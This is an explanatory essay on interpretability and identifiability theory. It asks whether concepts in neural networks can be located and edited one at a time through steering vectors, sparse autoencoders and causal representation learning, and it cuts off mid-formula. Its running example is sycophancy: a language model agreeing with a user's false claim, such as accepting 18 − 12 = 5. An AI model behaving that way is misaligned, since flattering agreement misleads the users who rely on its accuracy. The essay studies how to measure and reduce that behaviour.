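# Are the concepts inside a neural network identifiable enough to be edited one at a time?

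## What would it mean to identify a concept in a model and edit it alone?

Concept editing changes one property of a neural network's behaviour, such as its tone or its readiness to agree with the user, by altering numbers inside the network. Engineers choose the training procedure but not what the network learns from it, so nobody decides in advance where the network will represent a concept such as politeness or tense. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability, the study of what trained networks learn and how they compute, cites 1986 work by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues on how a network can spread a concept over many units. Anyone who wants to edit such a concept has to find the right combination of units, and more than one combination may fit the evidence.

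A concept here is any property of the input or output that can vary, such as sentiment, tense or agreement with the user. Agreement is a useful example because developers want to reduce one kind without reducing another. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes sycophantic agreement as a tendency to affirm a user's stated beliefs or preferences too readily, often at the cost of accuracy. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) defines it in a way that can be counted. Let c be the user's claim, y the model's answer and y* the correct answer. The model agrees when y = c, and the agreement is genuine if c = y* and sycophantic if c ≠ y*. For example, if a user writes that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model answers 5, the agreement is sycophantic, whereas it would be genuine if both gave 6. Vennemeyer and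 colleagues count only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, so that they don't mistake ignorance for sycophancy.

A selective edit would make the model agree less often with false claims but just as often with true ones. Making the model contradict everybody would not be selective, since it would also reject the correct answer, 6. Other concepts can be protected too, such as praise, fluency and arithmetic, but they have to be listed because no experiment can check that nothing else has changed.

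### Activations, directions and the tools for changing them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a position paper, writes the input as a⁽⁰⁾ and the computation at layer l as a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾), with the last layer giving the output. In a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens and adds one term, and a small feed-forward network adds another. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. If an experimenter adds a vector to it at one layer, that vector becomes part of the sum that all later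 layers work from.

An activation of d numbers is a point in a d-dimensional space, and a direction is a vector in that space along which a concept is thought to vary. The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that concepts correspond to directions and combine by addition. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, write it as

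z = Ac

where c lists the values of all the concepts in a text, z is the activation, and each column of the matrix A is the direction of one concept. Raising concept k by an amount λ, with the others fixed, moves the activation by λ times column k. If the hypothesis held and somebody handed us A, editing a concept alone would amount to adding one column. The trouble is that researchers observe z and have to work out both A and c.

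The simplest tool for reading a concept is a linear probe. A researcher collects labelled examples, records the activation h for each, and fits weights w and a threshold b so that w·h > b predicts the label. If the probe does well on fresh examples, the concept is linearly decodable at that layer. But a probe can also score highly by memorising which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) recounts that researchers introduced control tasks, which give word types random labels, to measure how well a probe can score by memorising alone.

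To change a concept, the usual first tool is a steering vector, and the usual recipe for one is a difference of means. Take a set D⁺ of examples that show the behaviour and a set D⁻ of examples that do not, and subtract the average activations:

w = (1/|D⁺|) Σ h(x⁺) − (1/|D⁻|) Σ h(x⁻)

While the model runs, one replaces h with h + αw. A positive α strengthens the behaviour and a negative α weakens it. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) uses pairs of examples that contain the same multiple-choice question but end with different answer letters, one displaying the behaviour and the other its opposite. The experimenters average the differences in h within each pair, which should cancel the question's contribution. They then add the result at every token position after the user's prompt.

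The difference of means, w, keeps whatever differs systematically between the two sets, so its meaning depends on which sets are compared. Suppose the activations contain a direction u for agreeing at all and a further direction v for agreeing with a falsehood. If we compare sycophantic agreement with correct disagreement, w is u + v, so subtracting it also suppresses agreement with true claims. If we compare sycophantic agreement with genuine agreement instead, u cancels, but every claim in D⁺ is false and every claim in D⁻ is true, so w also includes any direction along which the model encodes the truth of the claim.

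Probes and difference vectors need labels. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does without them. It consists of an encoder φ, which turns an activation a into a long list of numbers, and a decoder ψ, which rebuilds the activation from that list. Training minimises

‖a − ψ(φ(a))‖² + λ‖φ(a)‖₁

on average over many activations. The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many entries at once, so the network learns to write each activation as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, call any such map from activations to features a featurizer. A feature is one entry in the list, and an experimenter can turn it up or down and decode the result. People hope that each feature will match one concept, though the objective contains no term that refers to concepts.

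An operator can also change the weights, the parameters that the network uses on every input. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) compares steering with older methods that do this: fine-tuning on example answers, optimising for human preferences, and low-rank adapters, which reduce the resources needed for fine-tuning. A steering vector leaves the weights unchanged and acts as a learned bias on the activations, and the operator can later remove it. All of these methods, including steering, can cause spillover, where an edit aimed at one concept also changes a protected one.

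### When the evidence determines the answer

Whether the columns of A can be worked out is a question of identifiability. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives the standard definition. In a statistical model, each setting of the parameters θ gives a probability distribution P_θ over observations. The model is identifiable if different settings always give different distributions, that is, if P_θ₁ = P_θ₂ implies θ₁ = θ₂.

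Their example of a failure is a simulated coin. A computer draws a hidden number z from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then reports heads if z is above zero and tails otherwise. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so it is about 0.84 both when μ = 1 and σ = 1 and when μ = 2 and σ = 2. A million flips would give a precise estimate of that chance but would not help distinguish the two settings. A better estimation method would not help either, because the problem is in the model. Adding an assumption would help, since the data determine μ once σ is fixed at 1.

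Researchers usually don't need a strictly unique solution. It is harmless if two solutions list the same concepts in a different order or measure one of them in different units, so researchers define identifiability up to some class of transformations. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, calls a steering vector identifiable if no other vector, apart from its multiples, produces the same outputs for every prompt and every steering strength.

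The possible outcomes for a whole set of concepts fall into ordered levels. Here, c denotes the true concept values and ĉ denotes the values a method recovers.

| Outcome | Relation between ĉ and c | Effect of changing one recovered coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Not identified | ĉ may be any invertible remixing of c, including a curved one | Unknown, and possibly different for each input |
| Identified up to linear mixing | ĉ = Lc, with L an unknown invertible matrix | Moves a fixed blend of concepts |
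| Identified up to order and scale | ĉ = PDc, where D rescales the concepts and P reorders them | Moves one concept |

The position paper by Joshi and colleagues gives a short argument for why the bottom outcome is a risk. For any autoencoder that reconstructs its data well, we can apply an invertible transformation to the internal code and build the inverse into the decoder. The new autoencoder reconstructs the data exactly as well as the old one, so reconstruction error gives no reason to prefer either code. In nonlinear models, removing this ambiguity requires further assumptions or further structure in the data.

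Linear mixing, the middle outcome, preserves the information about each concept but can still make it hard to edit one alone. Let s be the strength of sycophantic agreement and g that of genuine agreement, and suppose a method recovers ĉ₁ = s + g and ĉ₂ = s − g. Since s is half the sum of the two coordinates, a probe trained on labelled examples can recover it. But lowering ĉ₁ by one unit while holding ĉ₂ fixed lowers s and g by half a unit each, which is the edit the developer wanted to avoid. Lowering only s requires equal reductions in both coordinates, and this can't be worked out from the coordinates themselves. This is why Joshi and colleagues, in their work on sparse shift autoencoders, hold that linear identifiability does not yield steering vectors for single concepts unless further labelled examples are available.

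How precisely a representation must be identified depends on the task. The position paper proposes that sorting inputs into two classes needs only a representation that is correct up to a linear map and a shift. Steering may need only a block of coordinates that belongs to one concept and is separate from other blocks, while editing individual pieces of knowledge requires identifying each element separately. A representation is disentangled when each coordinate corresponds to one concept, which is the strictest level of identification.

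### The same answer and the right answer

Two networks of the same kind, trained separately, can contain the same directions even if those directions don't match the factors that generated the data. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates two properties. A representation is statistically identifiable if every optimal solution of the training problem gives the same representation, up to a simple transformation such as a rotation. It is structurally identifiable if every optimal solution matches the factors that generated the data, also up to a simple transformation. In symbols, let f and f′ be the representations from two training runs, u the true factors, and h some transformation from the permitted class. The statistical property requires f ≈ h∘f′, and the structural one requires h∘f ≈ u. Both definitions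 allow a small error ε, since real training runs never agree perfectly.

If every run recovers the true factors, the runs must agree with one another, but runs can also agree without recovering them. Nelson and colleagues show this with ordinary regression. If you fit a straight line to data that follow a curve, there is exactly one best line under the usual conditions, and everyone with enough data will find it. For example, if y = x² and x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best line is y = x − 1/6. The slope and intercept are reproducible even though the process that produced the data is not linear.

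The same can happen with concepts. Every training run might produce a coordinate that blends sycophancy with politeness in the same proportions. The coordinates would match closely across runs, but editing one to reduce sycophancy would still make the model ruder. Repeatability is also much easier to test than the structural property, because it requires only two trained networks. Testing the structural property requires knowing the true factors, and nobody has a list of them for ordinary text.

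### Readable, used, changeable alone

Even after researchers correctly locate a concept, they can make three different claims about it: that they can read it from the activations, that the model uses it, and that they can change it without changing anything else on the list.

A probe can show that a concept correlates with a model's activations well enough to be read from them, but not that the model uses it. For example, an activation could have two entries, where the first records whether the user's claim is true and the later layers compute the answer from the second alone. A probe on the first entry would be perfect, yet deleting that entry would change no answers. To test for use, an experimenter has to intervene, for example by removing the decodable direction and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) takes another approach and ranks the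 same SAE features twice, by how closely they align with a probe's weights and by how strongly a small change in each one shifts the model's preference between "True" and "False", since the two rankings need not agree.

If adding a vector makes the model more sycophantic, the experimenter has found what Joshi and colleagues call a control handle. The vector may still combine several concepts, other vectors may work equally well, and the model may normally produce the behaviour in a different way.

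Changing a concept alone also requires more than finding a separate direction for it. Vennemeyer and colleagues point out that two features can lie in different directions without the model using them independently. The later layers might use a single sycophancy coordinate to compute both the answer and the amount of flattery around it, in which case an edit to that coordinate alone changes two behaviours. Mueller and colleagues distinguish independent features, each of which changes only its own concept, from disjoint features, which operate on non-overlapping subspaces (separate sets of directions). If one feature shifts sentiment and tense while another shifts topic and politeness, the two can be disjoint even though editing either one changes two concepts. Evidence for a selective edit therefore has to come from measuring the concepts it is supposed to leave unchanged. With sycophancy,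 that means counting how often the edited model still agrees that 18 − 12 = 6.

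## Why can observations alone not determine the concepts?

Statisticians studied the recovery of hidden concepts from data long before anyone trained a language model. In their version of the problem, each observation x is a function of several hidden variables, known as factors or sources, which correspond to concepts:

x = m(c₁, …, c_d)

The analyst has many samples of x but knows neither the mixing function m nor the factors. The usual example is a cocktail party, where several microphones record people talking at once and the analyst tries to recover each voice. Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the factors are statistically independent, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the others. It searches for a transformation of x whose outputs are independent and takes those outputs to be the factors.

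When the mixing is linear, assuming that the factors are independent is enough to recover them up to order and scale, with one exception. Suppose two independent factors are each uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, so that their joint values fill a square. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns the square into a diamond. Near the diamond's right-hand tip, the vertical coordinate must be close to zero, so the rotated coordinates depend on each other and the analyst can reject them. The analyst cannot do this with Gaussian (normally distributed) factors. The joint density of two independent standard normal variables depends only on c₁² + c₂², the squared distance from the origin, so it is the same after any rotation. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) treats this as the one important exception to the classical theory. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele,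 von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) states that linear independent component analysis identifies the factors up to order and scale if at most one of them is Gaussian.

### Independent variables that are still mixed

Independence is much less informative once m can be curved. The 2023 review by Hyvärinen and colleagues traces the problem to a construction that Darmois published in 1952. Take any two observed variables x₁ and x₂, and define a new variable by

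g(ξ₁, ξ₂) = P(x₂ < ξ₂ | x₁ = ξ₁)

Here g is the rank of x₂ among the cases with the same x₁, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The ranks are spread evenly over that range whatever x₁ is, so g is independent of x₁.

For example, suppose a commuter waits for a bus and then for a train, and the two waits are independent with the same exponential distribution. The commuter records the total wait x₁ and the train wait x₂. Given the total, the train wait is equally likely to be anything from zero up to that total, so Darmois's formula gives g = x₂/x₁, the train's share of the total. If the bus takes 2 minutes and the train takes 6, the total is 8 minutes and the share is 0.75. An analyst could explain the records by two independent waits or by an independent total and share, and both explanations fit perfectly. A linear model would exclude the second explanation because a share is a ratio, but a general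 nonlinear model allows it.

Under this construction, x₁ itself always qualifies as one of the independent factors, even when it is obviously a mixture. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this an "absurd case".

Hyvärinen and Pajunen extended the result to any number of variables in 1999. The textbook *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja, 2001) explains their method, which takes the variables one at a time and replaces each by its rank among cases that agree on all the components built so far. The resulting components are independent, and each is uniform between 0 and 1. If we apply a linear transformation to the data first, we generally get a different set of components, and no simple transformation turns one set into the other. There are infinitely many solutions unless something limits the mixing function. The textbook therefore distinguishes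 finding some set of independent components from finding the original sources, although the two tasks coincide in the linear case.

### The theorem of 2019

By the late 2010s many researchers were training neural networks to find disentangled representations of images without labels. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) answered them in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* with a theorem about complete mixing. Let d > 1, and let c = (c₁, …, c_d) have any distribution P with a density that factorises as p(c) = p(c₁) × … × p(c_d). Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f from the support of c (the set of values it can take) onto itself with two properties:

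- ∂fᵢ(u)/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 for every i and j, at almost every point u
- P(c ≤ u) = P(f(c) ≤ u) for every u in the support

The derivatives mean that changing any one original factor changes every new factor. The equal probabilities mean that the new factors have the same joint distribution as the original ones, so they are also independent. The condition d > 1 is needed because a single factor has no others to mix with.

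The proof builds f in four steps.

1. Replace each factor by its rank, uᵢ = Fᵢ(cᵢ), where Fᵢ is the factor's distribution function. The ranks are uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each rank to a standard normal value, nᵢ = Φ⁻¹(uᵢ), where Φ is the normal distribution function.
3. Multiply the vector n by an orthogonal matrix R that has no zero entries. Orthogonal matrices rotate or reflect without stretching, so the result n′ is again a set of independent standard normal variables.
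4. Undo the first two steps, ĉᵢ = Fᵢ⁻¹(Φ(n′ᵢ)), which gives each new factor the distribution of the old one.

By the chain rule, ∂ĉᵢ/∂cⱼ is the entry Rᵢⱼ multiplied by slopes that are almost never zero, so every old factor affects every new one. With two factors, any rotation works unless its angle is a multiple of 90 degrees. For larger d, Locatello and colleagues use the reflections R = I − 2vvᵀ, where v is a vector of length 1, and vary v to get infinitely many of them.

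### A 45-degree rotation

Suppose two factors, sentiment c₁ and politeness c₂, generate a set of texts. The factors are independent and each is uniform between 0 and 1, so Step 1 changes nothing. A 45-degree rotation gives n′₁ = (n₁ − n₂)/√2 and n′₂ = (n₁ + n₂)/√2. Texts A and B below are equally polite and differ only in sentiment.

| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| True factors c | (0.84, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) |
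| Normal values n | (1.00, 0.00) | (0.00, 0.00) |
| After rotation, n′ | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.00, 0.00) |
| Alternative factors ĉ | (0.76, 0.76) | (0.50, 0.50) |

The two texts differ in both coordinates of the alternative factors ĉ, but the data provide no evidence against those factors. Someone who believes in ĉ can describe the writing process as drawing ĉ₁ and ĉ₂ independently, reversing the rotation, and then producing the text as before. Every text has the same probability under both descriptions. A method that recovers c perfectly has therefore failed if ĉ are the true factors, and the data can't determine whether they are. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) stress in a follow-up, *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, that this remains so with infinite data.

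The mistake matters when someone edits a concept. Suppose a developer takes ĉ₁ to be sentiment and lowers it in Text A from 0.76 to 0.50, holding ĉ₂ fixed. Reversing the steps gives true factors of (0.69, 0.69), so sentiment has fallen by 0.15 and politeness has risen by 0.19. The same reduction of 0.26 in Text B gives (0.31, 0.69), where sentiment falls by 0.19. With linear mixing, the edit would still change a blend of concepts, but the blend would be the same for every text, whereas here it depends on the text.

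The theorem covers independent factors, but real concepts such as politeness and agreement tend to vary together. Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result for dependent factors, and Gresele and colleagues note that Darmois's construction provides one, because it produces independent components even from dependent sources. We can use it in place of steps 1 and 2 to turn dependent factors into independent normal values, rotate those values, and then reverse the construction. The result has the same distribution as the original factors, including their dependence. So even an analyst who knew exactly how politeness and agreement vary together could not use that knowledge to identify them.

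### What happened when researchers trained 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues also tested the methods of the time in practice, training more than 12,000 models across six methods, six strengths of regularisation (the extra penalty meant to encourage disentanglement), 50 random seeds and seven image datasets. All six methods were variants of the variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them, with a penalty that pushes the numbers towards a simple distribution. That distribution is usually a set of independent Gaussians, which also reintroduces the rotation problem, as Hyvärinen and colleagues observe.

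The images came from datasets such as Cars3D and dSprites, which contains simple shapes. In one dataset, the experimenters placed the shapes on patches of Munch's *The Scream*. They knew the true factors in every dataset, so they could score each model with six existing measures of disentanglement.

The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in these scores on average. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed, which sets, for example, a network's starting weights. A network with a poor regularisation setting often scored higher than one with a good setting because of the seed. The penalties largely achieved their immediate aim of making the codes sampled during training less correlated. However, the average codes, which researchers use as the representation, generally became more correlated as the penalty grew, except with one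 method.

This would matter less if researchers could pick out the good runs afterwards, but Locatello and colleagues found no way to do so without labels. Quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, showed no consistent relation to disentanglement. They also tried choosing a setting on one dataset and using it on another. Judged by the same measure, the transferred setting did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 59.3% of trials, and this fell to 54.9% when the measure changed too. Even with a good setting, the result still depends on the random seed. The longer journal version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), reached the same conclusions with over 14,000 models and eight datasets.

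These results show that six methods designed to favour disentangled solutions did not do so reliably, even on images with a few well-defined factors. They are several years old, concern small networks and artificial images, and can't rule out that untested methods or settings would work. The 2020 commentary mentions a proposal by Duan and colleagues to select runs by their stability, but stability is evidence only of statistical identifiability.

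### Real data may have more structure

The theorem rules out a method that succeeds for every possible generative model. Text and images come from particular processes, and Locatello and colleagues note that these may have structure a method could exploit. They conclude from the theorem that success requires inductive biases, meaning built-in preferences for some solutions over others, that suit the data. In the example above, a method that prefers the simplest mixing function would probably choose c, because the alternative description adds a curved rotation. That choice would be right if sentiment and politeness enter the text in a simple way. If the process were simpler in terms of ĉ, the same preference would lead to the wrong answer.

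Gresele and colleagues argue that the known counterexamples look contrived. In Darmois's solution, the first observed variable depends on only one of the recovered factors, as the total wait did above, and the rotated solution works only because it is fitted to the exact distribution of the factors. They propose that in nature each factor influences the observations in its own way, without being tuned to the others. They express this by requiring that small changes to different factors move x in directions at right angles to each other. *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis* (2023) proves that a condition of this type excludes Darmois's solutions when at most one factor is Gaussian. This does not prove that no other counterexamples exist, though researchers do have full identifiability proofs under some other assumptions.

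### An editor has the network as well as the data

Locatello and colleagues restrict their study to methods that use only samples of x. Someone editing a language model can also choose the prompts, read and change any activation, and run the rest of the network. Many questions therefore have definite answers, and the theorem doesn't apply to them. For example, if we add a given vector at layer 12 while the model processes a given prompt, the weights determine the resulting next-token probabilities, and anyone with the weights can compute them. This is true even if some other network could have fitted the training data equally well.

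The same problem arises when we train an autoencoder on a large sample of activations to find the unknown factors behind them. Each activation is a = m(c), where c stands for the factors and neither m nor c is known. The activation is then another observation, so the theorem applies with a in place of x. Any method that searches for independent factors behind the activations, without labels or limits on m, has the same infinite set of possible answers.

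One might hope that the rest of the network would settle the matter, since we know exactly how the later layers use a. Let G be the function that those layers compute, so that the output is y = G(m(c)). Because c = f⁻¹(ĉ), we can also write

y = G(m(f⁻¹(ĉ)))

Both formulas give the same output for every activation the factors can produce, including one an experimenter has altered. We can intervene to learn how the output changes when the activation moves from one point to another, but c and ĉ label the same points in two different ways. To prefer one, we need a further requirement, such as that changing the first coordinate should change the output's sentiment but not its politeness. To check that, we need a way to measure sentiment and politeness, which amounts to having labels.

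Restricting m can also rule out some alternatives. The linear representation hypothesis, under which a = Ac, rules out the curved rotation in the example, but still allows an ordinary rotation if the concepts are Gaussian. The network's architecture may also help identify the concepts, because it applies nonlinear functions to individual neurons and so treats those coordinates differently from arbitrary mixtures of them.

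It is also possible that the network itself computes with ĉ. Training on text might produce internal coordinates that mix sentiment and politeness, and an editor who located those coordinates exactly would still not have a separate control for each concept. To lower sentiment in Text A from 0.84 to 0.50 at constant politeness, the editor would have to lower both coordinates by 0.26. If the text were more polite, with c₂ = 0.84, the same change in sentiment would require lowering them by 0.26 and 0.16 respectively. No single vector added to these coordinates would produce the intended change in both texts.

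No one could detect this from unlabelled data, but an editor with labels can, by scoring the edited model's outputs for both concepts on varied prompts.

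## Which extra assumptions make the concepts identifiable?

The rotated factors ĉ fit a single dataset of texts perfectly, but they can fail on a second dataset in which the concepts vary differently but still turn into text in the same way. Suppose an analyst adds a set of product reviews in which sentiment varies more, so that its normal value n₁ has a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1. Politeness varies as before and is still independent of sentiment. In the reviews, the rotated values n′₁ and n′₂ have a correlation of 0.6, so assuming that the concepts are independent within each dataset rules out the 45-degree rotation.

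Comparing datasets also removes the unknown mixing function from the calculation. Let u be the dataset, or any other known condition, and u₀ a reference condition. The density of x is the density of c multiplied by a factor that depends on how much m stretches space around that point. This factor is the same in every dataset, so it cancels when we subtract the logarithms:

log p(x | u) − log p(x | u₀) = log p(c | u) − log p(c | u₀)

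The analyst can estimate the left-hand side from the data. Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, call the right-hand side an attribute potential and show that several existing identifiability proofs rely on it. Any alternative set of concepts must give the same potentials, and each proof adds assumptions under which few alternatives can.

### A label for each dataset

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, assume that the concepts are independent once we know a label u, such as a time period or a class. Their model, the identifiable variational autoencoder (iVAE), gives the d concepts the distribution

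p(c | u) = ∏ᵢ [Qᵢ(cᵢ) / Zᵢ(u)] exp[Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ(cᵢ) λᵢⱼ(u)]

The label affects each concept through k numbers λᵢⱼ(u), and the functions Tᵢⱼ specify which aspects of the concept's distribution those numbers control. For a Gaussian whose mean and variance both change, k = 2 and the functions are c and c². The mixing function can be any function that never maps two different sets of concept values to the same observation.

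The theorem needs dk + 1 values of the label. Subtracting the λ vector of one reference value from the other dk vectors must leave dk linearly independent vectors, which form an invertible matrix L. With 100 concepts and k = 2, this means at least 201 labelled conditions. In the proof, Khemakhem and colleagues write the log density for each condition and subtract the reference condition, which cancels every term that depends on x alone. The remaining equations are

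LᵀT(c) = L̃ᵀT̃(ĉ) + constant

where the tildes mark the alternative model. Multiplying by the inverse of Lᵀ shows that T(c) is a linear function of T̃(ĉ), so only linear mixing of the T values remains.

If k is at least 2, some smoothness assumptions remove this mixing too. Each Tᵢⱼ depends on one concept, so its mixed second derivative with respect to two different concepts is zero, and this forces each recovered coordinate to depend on a single concept. If k = 1, it is enough that each function T rises in some places and falls in others. The concepts are then recovered up to their order and a separate, possibly nonlinear, rescaling of each one. A step of fixed size along the recovered sentiment coordinate might therefore change sentiment a little in one text and a lot in another, but it would not change politeness.

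Gaussian concepts are an exception when only their means change. If the mean of n₁ rises by 1 in the reviews and its variance stays the same, both rotated values shift by 0.71 and remain independent. The analyst therefore can't rule out the rotation, however many such datasets they collect.

In simulations with five concepts and 40 conditions, the iVAE's recovered coordinates had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true ones, while three autoencoders that ignored the label did poorly. In language, politeness and agreement probably vary together even among texts by one author on one topic, which would violate the independence assumption. Khemakhem and colleagues withdrew their claim that the theorem covers discrete observations, so the theorem does not apply directly to tokens, though it could apply to activations.

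### Interventions on single concepts

Causal representation learning allows concepts to influence one another. It assumes that they follow a causal model and that the analyst has data from before and after a change to one part of that model. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes several kinds of these changes, called interventions. A soft intervention alters how a concept depends on its causes. A perfect intervention cuts the concept off from its causes but lets it vary at random, and a do-intervention fixes it at one value.

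Squires and colleagues study the linear case, where each concept is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise, and x = Gc. Ordinary data and one perfect intervention on each concept are enough to recover the concepts up to order and scale. In the worst case they are also necessary, as an example with two concepts shows. Let ε₁ and ε₂ be independent standard normal variables, and let c₂ = ε₂ in both of these models:

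| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First concept | c₁ = −c₂ + ε₁ | c₁ = ε₁ |
| First observed variable | −2c₁ + 2c₂ | −2c₁ + 4c₂ |
| Second observed variable | 2c₁ − c₂ | 2c₁ − 3c₂ |

Substituting for c₁ and c₂ gives x = (−2ε₁ + 4ε₂, 2ε₁ − 3ε₂) in both models. They still give the same x after an intervention reduces the variance of c₂ to 1/4. But to raise c₂ by one unit while keeping c₁ fixed, an editor would add (2, −1) under Model 1 and (4, −3) under Model 2. A perfect intervention on c₁ would distinguish the models, because it would break the link from c₂ to c₁ that exists only in Model 1.

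The proof compares inverse covariance matrices before and after an intervention. Intervening on one concept changes one mechanism, so the matrix changes by ppᵀ − qqᵀ, where q comes from the old mechanism and p from the new one. After a perfect intervention, p is proportional to the weights that read the concept from x. If the concept has no causes, q is proportional to the same weights, so the analyst can obtain them directly. For concepts that have causes, the proof separates p from q with a matrix decomposition that follows the causal order. Soft interventions generally reveal only which concepts lie upstream of which others.

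Squires and colleagues require at least as many observed variables as concepts, but a language model may represent more concepts than its activations have entries. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (Leyes Carreno, Meroni and Seigal, 2024) removes this restriction by using higher-order cumulants, which describe the shape of a distribution beyond its means and covariances. It also assumes one perfect intervention per concept.

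*Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) makes no assumption about how the concepts depend on one another, but requires the mixing function to be a polynomial with enough independent outputs. An autoencoder whose decoder is a polynomial of the same degree then recovers the concepts up to linear mixing and a shift. For example, with one concept and degree 2, the learned concept ĉ and its square ĉ² must both be polynomials of degree at most 2 in the true concept c. If ĉ had degree 2, ĉ² would have degree 4, so ĉ must be a linear function of c.

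A do-intervention, which holds one concept constant, removes the linear mixing. Ahuja and colleagues require one recovered coordinate to be constant in the same data. That coordinate is a weighted sum of all the concepts, and the others still vary freely, so their weights must be zero. One do-intervention per concept therefore recovers the concepts up to order, scale and shift. For general smooth mixing functions, each concept needs several do-interventions, and the recovery is only approximate. The theorem also covers data selected so that one concept takes a fixed value, such as images with the same background colour. An editor could likewise collect texts with the same level of formality, as long as the other concepts still varied in every direction.

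The required interventions depend on the causal model as well as on the mixing. Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) assume that the concepts follow a linear Gaussian causal model in *Learning linear causal representations from interventions under general nonlinear mixing*. With that assumption, they allow any smooth invertible mixing and need one perfect intervention on each concept. Von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023) drop the linear Gaussian assumption in *Nonparametric identifiability of causal representations from unknown interventions*. Their general theorem uses two different perfect interventions on each concept.

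All these interventions act on the concepts themselves. Adding an arbitrary vector to a language model's activations is not such an intervention, because it may change several concepts at once, and choosing a vector that changes only one requires already knowing that concept's direction. Someone editing a model could instead intervene on the text, for example by asking writers to vary their politeness at random, whether or not they agree with the reader.

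### Pairs of texts that share most concepts

Knowing that two texts differ in only one concept also helps. Texts A and B differ in sentiment but are equally polite, and both alternative factors change between them. An analyst who knows that only one concept changed can therefore reject those factors, even without knowing which concept it was. Across pairs that differ only in sentiment, one recovered coordinate must stay constant, so it can't depend on sentiment. Likewise, pairs that differ only in politeness show that the other coordinate can't depend on politeness.

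Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) prove in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* that concepts can be recovered from pairs of observations that share some concept values. Each pair consists of x = m(c) and x′ = m(c′), where c′ᵢ = cᵢ for every i in a set S of shared concepts. The theorem assumes that the concepts are independent. The analyst needs to know how many concepts are shared but does not need to know which. The shared sets must also vary enough that, for every concept, there is a nonzero chance that the sets of two randomly chosen pairs have only that concept in common. The concepts can then be recovered up to their order and a separate rescaling of each one.

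*Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (Brehmer, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) extends the approach to causally related concepts. Each pair shows the same case before and after a perfect intervention on an unknown concept, and every concept must have a chance of being the target. The random influences on all the other concepts must stay the same. Squires and colleagues consider unpaired data more realistic in fields such as biology, but text is easier to pair because a person or a model can rewrite it. However, a rewrite meant to change sentiment may also change length or formality. Sparse shift autoencoders relax the pairing requirement by allowing several unknown concepts to change within a pair.

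### Sparse dependencies and restricted decoders

If concepts persist over time, the pattern of which ones influence which from one step to the next can help identify them. Suppose sentiment at each step is 0.9 times its previous value plus noise, and politeness is 0.5 times its previous value plus noise. After the 45-degree rotation, each new coordinate is 0.7 times its own previous value plus 0.2 times the other's, plus noise. The true description needs two links between steps and the rotated one needs four, so we would choose the true one if we preferred fewer links. If both coefficients were 0.9, the rotated description would also need only two links, and counting links would not tell us which description is true.

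*Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (Lachapelle and colleagues, 2022) builds a general theory on this preference. The theory requires that each concept depend directly on only a few earlier concepts or outside actions, and that these influences vary enough. An argument similar to the iVAE proof reduces the ambiguity to linear mixing. Choosing the sparsest set of links then recovers the concepts up to order and rescaling, if the pattern of links distinguishes every concept from the others. Dictionary learning uses sparsity differently, by assuming that only a few concepts are active in each observation.

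Restricting the decoder can also help. In *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (2023), Lachapelle and colleagues assume that the observation is a sum, m(c) = m₁(c₁) + … + m_d(c_d), where each term depends on one concept or one block of concepts. Mixing the concepts usually creates products that an additive decoder can't produce. For example, a 45° rotation turns c₁² into (ĉ₁ + ĉ₂)²/2, which contains ĉ₁ĉ₂. This argument requires the decoder to be curved enough. It doesn't apply to the linear representation hypothesis, a = Ac, because a linear function stays additive under any linear mixing.

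Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, applied sparse dependencies to language models. They assume that the activation at token t is a linear function of concepts c_t, which follow

c_t = Σ_τ B_τ c_{t−τ} + M c_t + ε_t

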